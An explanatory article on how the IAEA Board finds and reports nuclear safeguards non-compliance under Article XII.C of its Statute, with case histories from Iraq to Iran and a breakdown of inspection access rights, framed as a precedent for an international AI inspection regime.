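# How the IAEA finds and reports nuclear safeguards violations, and what an AI inspection treaty would need when access is refused

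## What does Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute say?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna that promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not using them to make weapons. Its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force on 29 July 1957. Under Article XII.C of the Statute, when a state breaks its inspection agreement, the Agency's governing board tells the state to correct the breach and reports it to the United Nations Security Council. In *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, former head of IAEA inspections Olli Heinonen counts four states that the board found in breach and reported to the Council for action: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria. The article is an obvious precedent for deciding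 what an international body that inspects AI developers should do when a company or government refuses access.

The IAEA Statute divides the Agency's work among three organs. The General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, meets once a year. The Board of Governors (the Board) has 35 member states and does most of the governing. The General Conference elects 22 of them by region for two-year terms, and the outgoing Board designates the rest as the most advanced in nuclear technology. The Board decides questions other than the budget by a simple majority of those present and voting, unless it chooses to require more, and no state has a veto. The Secretariat is the staff, including the inspectors, and it collects the facts that the Board judges. It works under a Director General whom the Board appoints for four years with the Conference's approval, and its staff may not take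 instructions from any government.

### Why states without nuclear weapons let inspectors in

The duty to accept inspection comes from a different treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in force since 1970. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, sets out its terms in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, because only they had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other state that joins promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept the Agency's "safeguards", meaning its accounting checks, surveillance and inspections. In return, it keeps the right to peaceful nuclear technology and to trade in it, and the five weapon states promise to negotiate on disarmament.

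States also have a commercial reason to accept inspections. All parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, undertake not to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards. A government that wants to buy reactor fuel abroad therefore has to let inspectors in. A state that has no bomb programme also benefits from evidence that its neighbours have none.

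The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no inspectorate of its own and no clause on penalties. It requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. All the rules on procedure and on the consequences of a violation are in that agreement and the IAEA's Statute.

That agreement is a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In it the state accepts safeguards on all its "source or special fissionable material" in all peaceful nuclear activities on its territory or under its control anywhere. Source material means natural uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material means enriched uranium and plutonium. The Agency has the right and the obligation to apply the safeguards, solely to verify that the material does not go into nuclear explosives. The template for these agreements is IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972),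 which specialists cite by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The Board approved it in April 1971, according to the IAEA safeguards glossary. Each state signs its own version. Iran's is IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), which has been in force since 15 May 1974.

Under the template, the state keeps and reports accounts of its nuclear material, and the Agency checks them against its own measurements. The aim is to detect in good time the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one explosive device. UNIDIR gives the thresholds as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agreement lasts only as long as the state stays in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

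The five weapon states have no such duty. Under voluntary offers, each chooses which civilian facilities to open to the Agency. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular items.

An Additional Protocol is a separate agreement that supplements a state's safeguards agreement, and a state may decline it. According to the IAEA, experience in North Korea and elsewhere had shown that inspectors must also look for material and activities that a state has not declared. Some of the measures for doing this needed legal powers that existing agreements did not provide, so the Board approved a model protocol in May 1997. A state with a protocol declares much more, including research that involves no nuclear material, and gives inspectors access to every part of its fuel cycle, from mines to waste storage.

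Most states have signed up. The IAEA counted 191 states with some safeguards agreement in force on 30 June 2025, of which 138 had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. But Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* still listed 47 states at the end of 2024 with the comprehensive agreement alone. Heinonen adds that none of the eight states whose breaches had come before the Board by 2020 had a protocol in force at the time. (One can read that as a sign that protocols deter cheating, or as a sign that governments with something to hide do not sign them. Eight cases cannot settle it.)

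### The steps of Article XII.C

Article XII.C is a single dense paragraph. Taken apart, it runs like this:

1. The inspectors determine whether the state is keeping to its agreement, and report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General transmits the report to the Board.
3. The Board calls on the state to remedy "forthwith" any non-compliance that the Board finds to have occurred.
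4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, to the Security Council and to the UN General Assembly.
5. If the state does not take fully corrective action within a reasonable time, the Board may cut or suspend assistance to it, and may call for the return of materials and equipment.
6. The Agency may also suspend the state's rights as a member, under Article XIX.

The most important decision, whether the state has broken its agreement, appears only in a subordinate clause in the third step. The Statute does not define non-compliance, set a standard of proof or give the Board a deadline to decide. John Carlson, writing for the Vienna think tank VCDNP (2022), found it surprising that there were still no accepted definitions after a series of cases.

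The first four steps use the word "shall", and the last two use "may". States still argue over whether "shall" leaves the Board any room to hold back a report. Only the fifth step depends on the state failing to take corrective action, so on the plain wording, the Board does not have to give the state time to correct the non-compliance before reporting it to the Security Council.

In practice, the early steps take longer than the text of Article XII.C suggests. Inspectors start from what UNIDIR calls a discrepancy, such as a mismatch between a plant's records and what they observed there. If a significant quantity of material is involved, the matter becomes a possible "anomaly" and goes to the Director General. The state gets the first chance to explain. Lawyers and policy staff work with the safeguards department on the report that eventually goes to the Board in the Director General's name.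 Heinonen notes that the Secretariat sometimes avoided the word "non-compliance" and left that judgement to the Board. If the Board then decides to report the state, it asks the Director General to forward the document to the UN in New York. The General Conference has a say over the Agency's other reports to the UN, but the Statute exempts reports under Article XII.C, so the Board can send them without anyone's approval.

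The Board's own penalties are weak. Cutting assistance hurts a state only if it receives some, and the Board can ask for the return only of what somebody supplied, so neither penalty does much to a country that mines its own uranium and builds its own enrichment machines. Suspension under Article XIX is harder to bring about. The member must have "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement under it, the Board must recommend suspension, and the General Conference must approve it by a two-thirds majority. Suspension also has limited effect, because the state loses the exercise of its membership rights but its safeguards agreement is a separate contract that does not depend on membership (the 1972 template even has terms for states that do not belong to the Agency). Heinonen concludes that the Agency has neither the authority nor the means to stop a diversion physically, which leaves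 reporting as its main tool.

### Where the "recipient State" comes from

Article XII.C directs the Board's demand at the "recipient State or States" because the drafters expected inspected countries to be receiving nuclear assistance through the Agency. Much of the original text, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957), describes how this assistance would work. Members would make uranium and other materials available to the Agency, which could store and guard them. A state wanting a reactor would submit a project for the Board to assess. If the Board approved, the state would sign an agreement not to use the assistance to further any military purpose and to accept safeguards on the project.

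The inspectors in Article XII.C were to check those undertakings and "all other conditions of the project". The recipient was whoever had received the goods, so the penalties make sense as those of a supplier, which stops deliveries and asks for its property back when a customer cheats. States have amended the Statute three times, in 1963, 1973 and 1989, but have not changed Article XII.C.

Article XII.C came to cover much more than the Agency's own projects because a second clause in Article III.A.5 lets the Agency apply safeguards "at the request of the parties, to any bilateral or multilateral arrangement". The opening words of Article XII extend its inspection rights to such arrangements. The first were bilateral deals in which supplier states had the right to inspect their customers themselves, and some suppliers and their customers later asked the Agency to take over. According to the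 IAEA glossary, the Agency's 1961 rules covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts and small research facilities. By 1968 it had rules for reactors of any size and for plants that reprocess spent fuel or fabricate new fuel, but they still applied only to the items listed in an agreement.

Legally, the Non-Proliferation Treaty was another multilateral arrangement whose parties had asked for safeguards, though a much larger one. A state could now be a "recipient State" even if it had never received any uranium through the Agency.

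Paragraph 19 of the 1972 template lets the Board make the reports provided for in Article XII.C if it finds that the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board may also take the article's other measures "where applicable", wording that implicitly allows for cases where there is no assistance to cut. The template's test differs from the one in the Statute. The Agency's inability to verify is enough, and the Board does not have to establish that material went missing or even that the state broke a particular rule, so this provision is more dangerous than the Statute's for a state that shuts inspectors out.

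To protect the state, the Board must consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. But once the Board has made its finding, the state cannot take that finding to arbitration, as it can most other disputes about the agreement. The state also cannot use a pending dispute to delay urgent action, because paragraph 18 allows the Board to call for action it considers essential and urgent whether or not the parties are already in arbitration.

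The Agency can also report to the Security Council without using Article XII.C. Under Article III.B.4, if the Agency's work raises questions within the Council's competence, it "shall notify the Security Council". The Agency does not need to find non-compliance first, and the question need not concern a breach. The Board can therefore bring a situation that it thinks threatens international peace to the Council without deciding whether the state has violated anything. Such a notification does not include a demand for a remedy, but Article III.B.4 allows the Agency to use the measures in Article XII.C as well.

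### What the Security Council can do with a report

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent, the same five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The United Nations Charter does not require the Council to act on an IAEA report or to respond by any date. The Council may discuss the report and take no further action. It may also investigate and recommend terms of settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes.

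To coerce a state under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The IAEA Board cannot make that determination for it, and a safeguards violation does not always justify one. A laboratory's failure to declare a few grams of plutonium, for example, breaches a safeguards agreement without threatening the peace. Once the Council has made the determination, it can order provisional measures (Article 40), economic and diplomatic sanctions (Article 41) or, if it considers sanctions inadequate, military action (Article 42). Under Article 25, every UN member has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. Unlike the Agency, the Council can therefore oblige third states to stop trading with the offender, and it can impose inspections that go beyond the offender's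 own agreement, as it did with Iraq in 1991.

Any such decision needs nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". A vote against by any of the five is a veto, but by long practice an abstention is not. Procedural decisions need nine votes from any members and can't be vetoed. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in decisions under Chapter VI and in a related case on regional settlement, so a permanent member may veto Chapter VII measures against an ally or itself.

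The General Assembly receives the same report. No member has a veto there, but the Assembly can't compel states to act. It can discuss the matter and make recommendations, although it can't make recommendations while the Security Council is dealing with the question unless the Council asks for them. If the matter calls for action, the Assembly must refer it to the Council.

After the Board reports a state to the UN Security Council, the state has the same obligations as before until the Council makes a decision, which requires nine votes in favour and no permanent member voting against. Those obligations are set out in the state's safeguards agreement, and the Board has already called on the state to comply with them.

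## What counts as non-compliance, and must the Board report it?

The duties in Article XII.C begin only once the Board finds non-compliance, and IAEA members have never agreed what non-compliance is. The closest thing to an official definition is an entry in the Agency's 2022 safeguards glossary. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, quotes it as "a violation by a State of its obligations under its safeguards agreement" and notes that the glossary has no legal status. Nobody applies this definition literally, which would make a form that arrives a week late count as non-compliance. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, describes a running list of discrepancies and anomalies that the head of safeguards gives the Director General every month, most of which have mundane causes such as broken equipment. The Board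 has to decide case by case where the threshold for non-compliance lies between such discrepancies and a hidden bomb programme.

### A serious breach, or whatever the governors decide

John Carlson, who used to run Australia's nuclear safeguards office, argues for a legal threshold. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, equates non-compliance with a "material breach", a treaty-law term for violating a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose. He reasons that because the Statute sends non-compliance to the Security Council, which is responsible for international peace, only a breach serious enough for the Council should count.

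The Statute has inspectors check compliance with "all" conditions of an agreement. In *Defining Noncompliance* (2009), Carlson conceded that this seems to make any lapse count as non-compliance, but argued that the Board and the Security Council would then have time for little else. He proposed asking instead whether a breach has actual or potential significance for the spread of nuclear weapons. Relevant factors are whether the undeclared work involved enriching uranium or separating plutonium, whether the quantities, or plans to increase them, suggested an intention to make weapons, and whether the state has broken the rules repeatedly or obstructed inspectors.

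Undeclared material is the hard category for this approach because governments also fail to declare things for innocent reasons, such as a badly trained regulator. Carlson would presume that the omission may be part of a diversion. The state would then have to satisfy the Agency that it was not, and the Board would decide on the balance of probabilities.

Trevor Findlay, a former Australian diplomat who studied eight cases that came before the Board from 1991 onwards, gives a more political account. He found that none of them followed the procedure in the Statute. The governors represent governments with their own interests and allegiances, they dislike reporting a fellow member, and the evidence is seldom overwhelming, so they tend to ask for another inspection and another report. They may also prefer to keep a case in Vienna rather than send it to the Security Council, where action could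 be vetoed.

Findlay does not see this as a defect. When an international commission on disarmament recommended in 2009 that the IAEA confine itself to technical criteria and leave the political consequences to the Council, he called the idea ill-judged, arguing that the governors know more about safeguards than their colleagues in New York. Carlson also thinks the Board must use judgement, but the two disagree about whether to write the criteria down. Australia suggested guidelines in 2004, and Carlson argued that without consistency the Board's decisions would lose credibility. Findlay expects any definition to fail in the ambiguous cases where it would be needed. The Board has not pursued the question further.

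The votes support Findlay's description. The Board made its first finding, against Iraq, in July 1991, with 31 votes in favour and three abstentions. Iraq, then a Board member, cast the only vote against. The finding against Iran in September 2005 drew 22 votes in favour, one against and 12 abstentions. Findlay compared these with the votes on North Korea in 1993 and Syria in 2011 and found that support fell each time. He attributes most of the split to differences between Western states and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries. But Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, adds that the cases had also become more technical and the data more ambiguous, and that accused states such as Iran and Syria had begun to support each other.

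Four votes are weak evidence of a trend. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council had already ordered it to disarm, so the 31 votes against it were not a typical result. The decision to report Iran in February 2006 also won 27 votes, five more than the finding of non-compliance had. Abstentions rose from three on the Iraq finding to 12 on the Iran finding, while only one governor voted against each. A divided Board can still make a finding by simple majority, but a government found non-compliant by 22 votes out of 35 can point out that more than a third of the Board did not support the finding.

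### "Shall" against "may"

Under the Statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance it has found to the Security Council, but under paragraph 19 of the 1972 template it "may make the reports" that the Statute provides for. Lawyers have argued for two decades about which wording takes precedence.

Findlay sets out the case for "may" made by Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA legal adviser. She argues that the Agency's relationship with an inspected state rests on their agreement. The Statute is not "self-executing", meaning that its safeguards provisions have no effect on a state until it signs an agreement that applies them. Some states with safeguards agreements do not belong to the IAEA, so a report on one of them can hardly depend on the Statute. On this view, paragraph 19 governs, and the Board can choose whether to report non-compliance.

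The reply is that the Statute binds the Board and the Secretariat whatever the Agency has agreed with a particular state, and that paragraph 19 refers back to Article XII.C. Carlson agrees with Rockwood that the inspection rights in Article XII.A need a separate agreement to spell them out, but writes that the Agency's powers and duties in Article XII.C do not. He reads "may" as granting a power. The drafters of the template doubted that inspectors would catch a state diverting material, so they allowed the Board to report to the United Nations on the basis of unresolved suspicion. If the Board has found non-compliance, "shall" still applies.

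Both sides cite the negotiations in the Board committee that drafted the template. The Secretariat cites the committee's records as evidence that the drafters wanted the Board to have "greater flexibility in the conclusions it may reach and the consequences thereof". Carlson relies on a review that American participants compiled in 1984, according to which paragraph 19 is meant to let the Board act even without a definitive finding. The words about consequences support the Secretariat, but they are its own summary of records that outsiders cannot consult. Carlson's reading seems better on the text alone, because it gives each verb an effect, whereas on Rockwood's reading the "shall" would have no force against any state with a comprehensive agreement.

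### The legal advice of 2003

The IAEA's lawyers did not have to address this question until the Iran case. The Board's governors had broadly agreed that Iraq, Romania and North Korea were in non-compliance and that the Security Council should know, but in 2003 they disagreed about Iran. The United States pressed Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to use the word "non-compliance" in his reports on Iran's undeclared nuclear work, expecting that this would automatically send the case to the Council. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Iran and did not want a finding of non-compliance yet. ElBaradei asked his legal office what he was required to do.

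According to Findlay, the lawyers answered that the Director General could decide whether and when to report non-compliance to the Board, and whether to use that word. They saw no difference in meaning between "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply". In a note dated 28 November 2003, the Secretariat applied the same reasoning to the Board and concluded that reporting a finding to the Security Council "is discretionary, and that discretion lies with the Board". The Secretariat did not show the Board this conclusion.

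The advice is odd, because if "breach" and "non-compliance" mean the same, a Director General who reports a breach has reported non-compliance, and Article XII.C should apply whichever word he uses. In practice the words had different effects. ElBaradei wrote on 10 November that Iran had committed "breaches of its obligation to comply", and the Board repeated "breaches" in its resolution later that month, but nobody reported the matter to the Security Council. ElBaradei explained in his memoirs that he avoided "non-compliance" so as not to prejudice the Board. The Secretariat has avoided the term since then, and Findlay found no use of it in the later reports on Libya, South Korea, Egypt or Syria.

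Australia's delegation objected at the time that the Secretariat had let politics into what should have been a technical recommendation. Carlson objects on legal grounds, arguing that Article XII.C makes inspectors responsible for determining compliance, so their report should make clear whether they think the facts amount to non-compliance, and the Director General's only duty is to pass it on. Findlay defends the Secretariat, arguing that the inspectors would be badly damaged if they made an accusation and the Board rejected it, and that accurate facts are enough for governors to act on. That protects the staff, but it also means that the Board, a body of governments, now gives the first formal verdict on a state, with no technical judgement on record for it to depart from.

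### Four cases below the threshold of a crisis

Romania, Libya, South Korea and Egypt show how the Board has used its discretion when no confrontation was under way.

In April 1992 Romania's new government asked the IAEA to inspect a research institute at Pitești, where it had discovered that the Ceaușescu regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. Inspectors confirmed it within weeks. The amount was about one eighty-thousandth of the 8 kilograms that the Agency counts as significant, but Hans Blix, then Director General, reported it to the Board in person. He cited his duty to report "any non-compliance" and said that small quantities did not excuse a state. The next day the chair of the Board announced that the governors were satisfied with Romania's corrective action and wanted the Security Council told "for information purposes". ElBaradei later wrote that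 the new government's aim had been to discredit Ceaușescu further.

Libya had done far more. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that he was giving up his weapons programmes. Libyan officials told the IAEA that they had worked on uranium enrichment for more than a decade and had obtained documents on designing and building a nuclear weapon. ElBaradei reported a "breach", which the Board called non-compliance. Citing Article XII.C, the Board praised Libya for its cooperation and asked him to report the matter to the Council "for information purposes only".

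Findlay attributes the last phrase to what governments wanted at the time. Libya had watched the invasion of Iraq and sought reassurance that no Security Council member would treat the report as grounds for an attack. Other governments knew that treating Libya gently might encourage Iran to confess too. The phrase could not bind the Security Council, but its five permanent members all sat on the Board and at least acquiesced in the wording. The Council's president responded with a statement welcoming Libya's steps.

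In August 2004, while preparing its first declaration under its Additional Protocol, South Korea disclosed that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers in 2000 to produce about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. Further inspections and questions revealed older work, including a chemical enrichment experiment around 1980 and experiments on separating plutonium. The government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge. ElBaradei reported "failures" to declare, which he called a matter of "serious concern". The Board held no vote and made no finding. Its chair said in summary that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign of the experiments continuing.

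Pierre Goldschmidt, the head of IAEA safeguards at the time, thought South Korea was clearly in non-compliance and called the outcome an unfortunate, politically motivated precedent. He pointed out that South Korea had refused requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003, and in 1999 had refused to acknowledge the plutonium experiments. US State Department officials did not want an ally to be treated like Iran, and South Korea lobbied hard in Washington to avoid that treatment. The American ambassador told the Board that the violation did not merit a report to the Council. ElBaradei felt vindicated, because the United States had accepted for South Korea the distinction between grades of non-compliance that it had rejected for Iran.

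Egypt's case reached the Board because safeguards staff noticed scientific publications describing nuclear work that Egypt had never declared. In February 2005, ElBaradei reported "repeated failures", some between 15 and 40 years old. The Board endorsed his report through another chair's summary and made no finding. According to Heinonen, Goldschmidt had wanted a formal accusation here too.

The table combines the factors that Carlson listed in 2009 with the outcomes that Findlay records.

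| | Romania (1992) | Libya (2004) | South Korea (2004) | Egypt (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion or evidence of a weapons purpose | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Undeclared production of fissile material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but none separated |
| Intention to scale up production | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Obstruction, for example after discovery | No | No | No | No |
| Director General's wording | Non-compliance | Breach | Failures; serious concern | Repeated failures; concern |
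| Board's response | Finding, by chair's statement | Finding, by resolution | No finding | No finding |
| Report to the Security Council | For information | For information | None | None |

Carlson's factors separate the cases involving purpose and ambition from those involving careless laboratories, but he drew up the list after the Board had decided, so the fit proves little. His "no" for obstruction by South Korea is also hard to reconcile with the refused visits, unless he counts only what a state does after discovery. Quantity alone would put Romania's plutonium and South Korea's uranium in the same category. The Romanian government wanted a finding of non-compliance and the South Korean government fought one, which explains the different outcomes at least as well as any legal test.

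None of the four cases settles whether "shall" obliges the Board to report non-compliance. Findlay counts South Korea and Egypt as examples of the Board using its discretion not to report. Someone who reads "shall" as mandatory can reply that the Board had made no finding of non-compliance, so it had nothing to report. A duty to report therefore achieves little if the Board can choose whether to make a finding.

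### Can the Board keep a finding to itself?

In September 2026 France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored a resolution to report Iran to the Security Council, more than a year after the Board had found Iran in non-compliance. Their joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), calls reporting a "mandatory obligation" that the Board had repeatedly deferred. On this view, the Board may decide when to report but must eventually do so.

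The Statute leaves room for that, because it sets no time limit for the report, as Carlson noted in 2009. The record also fits, since the Board reported all six states it made findings against before 2025 (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria). It delayed the report on Iran from September 2005 to February 2006 but did not refuse to make it. In practical terms, if a finding could lapse, a state would do best to wait until the governors lost interest. The weak point is that, without a deadline, the Board can defer the report at every meeting and so in effect refuse for years to make it, which the sponsors say it may never do.

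Those who want the Board to have room to bargain point out that the IAEA can do little by itself. The threat of a report is one of its few means of pressure. Once the Board sends the report, the case passes to a Security Council that may be deadlocked or may ignore it, as it did for some years with North Korea. Pressing too hard may also drive a state out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. ElBaradei feared that Iran would follow North Korea in leaving. Quiet handling has sometimes worked. In 1981 the Director General told the Board that his staff could no longer verify the fuel at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. He did not allege a breach, and both governments agreed to additional safeguards.

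The state may use the time to destroy evidence or wear the inspectors down. Findlay, who favours flexibility, says Iran and Syria played for time in this way. The sponsors of the 2026 resolution make the same complaint about the Board's patience since 2025. Bargaining also depends on the state believing that a report will eventually come, so people who want the Board to have discretion have reason to hope that nobody expects it to wait forever.

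Goldschmidt proposed removing the Board's discretion by having it treat any special report on a state as a report of non-compliance, unless the Secretariat says otherwise, and forward it automatically to the Security Council. Findlay rejects the automatic step but wants the Board to send such cases to the Council at least for information. Findlay's proposal is probably the best available compromise. It would have caused South Korea and Egypt some embarrassment and made the charge of favouritism much harder to bring.

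Critics of the findings against Iran argue that the Board has no legal basis for a finding unless it can prove diversion. A safeguards agreement exists for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nuclear material does not go into weapons, and paragraph 19 mentions only diversion. If the IAEA's lawyers are right that the agreement governs and the Statute does not, a list of late or missing declarations seems a weak basis for a report to the Security Council. According to the American review that Carlson cites, the drafters wanted to protect states against "trivial" issues that did not concern diversion. The Agency's 2001 glossary described diversion, under comprehensive agreements, as the undeclared removal of declared material from a safeguarded facility. For years after the 2005 finding, the Director General's reports stated that the Agency continued to verify the non-diversion of Iran's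 declared material. Iran could cite the glossary and these reports together to argue that it had not diverted material by the Agency's own definition.

The text of paragraph 19 contradicts this argument. Its "not able to verify" test requires no proof of diversion, and the paragraph covers all material "required to be safeguarded", including any that a state has hidden. Carlson points out that the glossary offered its description as an illustration. The Board's practice also contradicts the critics. Its first finding, against Iraq, followed a report that stressed Iraq's failure to put all its nuclear material under safeguards, and its finding against Libya rested on failures to meet the requirements of Libya's agreement. In 2009, years after the Board had found Iran in non-compliance, Carlson still listed diversion there as "under investigation".

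But if the Board can find non-compliance without proof of diversion, nobody can cite its finding as that proof. Alvira makes this point about June 2025, when the Board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement, but not that it was building a bomb. Israel attacked Iran a day later, having reportedly timed the strikes to follow the resolution.

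## What does refusing an inspector amount to in law?

A state that turns an inspector away may be breaking its safeguards agreement, using a right the agreement gives it, or withdrawing access it had given voluntarily, depending on what the inspector came to do. The IAEA's 1972 template for these agreements provides for several kinds of inspection, each with its own conditions, and a state with an Additional Protocol must allow further access.

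### Routine and ad hoc inspections

Most inspections are routine. Inspectors compare a plant's reports with its records, measure the nuclear material and investigate any that seems to be missing. They have access only to the records and to "strategic points", which are places in the plant that the state and the Agency have agreed on in advance. Before those points are agreed on, inspectors use ad hoc inspections to check the state's first declaration. During these inspections, they may go anywhere that the declaration, or an inspection connected with it, indicates there is nuclear material. Ad hoc inspections also cover shipments into and out of the country.

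The template limits how much routine inspection a state must accept. A facility with very little nuclear material gets at most one routine inspection a year, and each larger reactor adds 50 inspector-days to the national maximum. Ungerer (1971), West Germany's representative in Vienna, wrote in *safeguards* that the strategic points and these limits were among the guarantees against undue interference that mattered most to countries with large nuclear industries.

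Within those limits, turning inspectors away is a clear breach. The Agency "shall have the right to make inspections", and the state must take the steps inspectors need to do their work effectively. The state consented when it signed, so the Agency does not have to ask again.

A state may, however, reject individual inspectors without committing a violation. The Director General proposes each inspector, the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts, and it can later ask him to withdraw an inspector it accepted. If a state's repeated rejections impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action", which the template does not define. The model Additional Protocol, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints, sets firmer deadlines. A state that stays silent for three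 months counts as having accepted the inspector, and it must issue a visa within one month of a request, where the template requires only "as quickly as possible".

### Special inspections

Routine inspections take place where the state has declared nuclear material, but a special inspection can take place elsewhere. Under paragraph 73 of the template, the Agency may carry one out if it considers that the state's information, including its explanations and what routine inspections have found, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". The Agency makes that judgement itself, and the paragraph does not require evidence of wrongdoing.

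Paragraph 77 makes the right much weaker. The state and the Agency must consult "forthwith", after which the Agency may obtain the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they can't agree, the question goes to the Board or to arbitrators. A state that refuses during the consultation can argue that it hasn't yet broken its agreement, because the template includes a procedure for settling such disagreements.

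Carlson takes a harder line. He regards refusing cooperation as a material breach and gives failure to facilitate a special inspection as an example, but only if the state makes no good-faith effort to satisfy the Agency in some other way. The two positions differ less than they appear to. A first refusal can be part of an honest consultation, but a state that still refuses after the Board or a tribunal has backed the Agency's request can hardly argue that it is merely consulting.

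The Agency seldom requests special inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) attributes this to a restrictively high bar, because most specialists consider a special inspection appropriate only when the Agency already has credible evidence of a violation. Paragraph 73 requires much less than that. Under the higher standard, a request amounts to an accusation, which gives the Secretariat a reason not to make one. Only North Korea, in 1993, has refused a special inspection that the Agency formally requested.

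### Design information and modified Code 3.1

The template requires a state to tell the Agency about the design of a new facility "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced". The state must describe the facility's purpose, its capacity and how nuclear material will flow through it. Inspectors use this information to choose the strategic points, and may visit to check that the building matches the description. The template leaves the time limits to the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed rules that each state negotiates with the Agency.

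Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements sets out when a state must hand over design information. The modified version applies even to facilities that a state is still planning, so the Agency has time to prepare and ask questions before construction begins. Iran accepted the modified version in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was suspending that version and returning to the older one. The Agency replied that a state cannot change Subsidiary Arrangements unilaterally, and that Iran's agreement has no mechanism for suspending them.

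Lawyers have disagreed about what kind of wrong this was. In a 2009 article for the Carnegie Endowment, James Acton argued that Iran was in non-compliance because it needed the IAEA's permission to change the rule. Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) summarises the dispute that followed. Acton regards Subsidiary Arrangements as contracts, while the legal scholar Dan Joyner concluded that they may have no legal force.

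The Agency's own lawyer took a position somewhere between them. IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) addresses Iran's refusals to apply the modified Code, to provide design information for a planned power plant at Darkhovin, and to let inspectors into the IR-40, a heavy-water reactor. Mercille's *Iran nuclear program* (2009) reproduces a passage in which the journalist Gareth Porter quotes the adviser on the Code. The adviser said that going back to the old version was "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements, but that it was "difficult to conclude" that this in itself breached the Safeguards Agreement "as such". An American diplomatic cable obtained by WikiLeaks, *09UNVIEVIENNA93* (2009), gives a similar account, extends it to the IR-40 and includes a complaint that he was playing down the implications.

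Joyner's view is hard to reconcile with the template, which requires the Subsidiary Arrangements to contain the time limits, because those limits would have little force if they weren't binding. The adviser's distinction is more defensible but still generous to Iran, since a government that has drawn up plans for a plant and withholds them is not obviously providing them "as early as possible".

The Board has since called the modified Code a legal obligation, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). But that resolution bases its finding of non-compliance on Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material, and mentions the Code in a different paragraph. It is still undecided whether breaking the Code would be enough on its own for a finding of non-compliance.

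### Complementary access under the Additional Protocol

A state with an Additional Protocol in force is legally required to give the Agency "complementary access". The Agency gives at least 24 hours' written notice, with reasons. If inspectors are already visiting a nuclear site and want to see another building there, two hours' notice is enough, or less in exceptional circumstances. The Agency can use this access selectively at nuclear sites, to make sure that nothing there is undeclared, and elsewhere to resolve a particular question or inconsistency. It must not use the access to check the state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

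The strength of the duty varies with the place. The state must let inspectors into a nuclear site or a facility it has closed down. The duty is weaker at other places, such as a laboratory doing fuel research without nuclear material, or a location the Agency has chosen for environmental sampling. There, a state that is "unable to provide such access" must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the Agency by other means, without delay. The protocol does not define "unable", and a government that does not want to open a building has an obvious interest in reading the word broadly. The state may also ask for "managed access", meaning arrangements to protect commercial secrets, safety or information useful to bomb-makers. Those arrangements must still let inspectors do the work needed to give credible assurance.

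A state without an additional protocol has none of these obligations. States negotiating the protocol disagreed about how much of this the older agreements already allowed. *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (Arms Control Law, 2014) quotes a study of those talks that describes the need for new legal authority as fundamental to many of the decisions. Governments sometimes give inspectors more access than they have to, and they may withdraw it at any time. The Agency can then request a special inspection of the same place, which the state has to deal with under its agreement rather than as a courtesy.

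| Access | Where inspectors may go | Notice | If the state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc inspection | Wherever the first declaration, or related inspections, indicate nuclear material; shipments in and out | A week; 24 hours for shipments | Breach |
| Routine inspection | Strategic points and records | 24 hours at plants and sealed stores holding plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%; a week elsewhere; none for some random checks | Breach |
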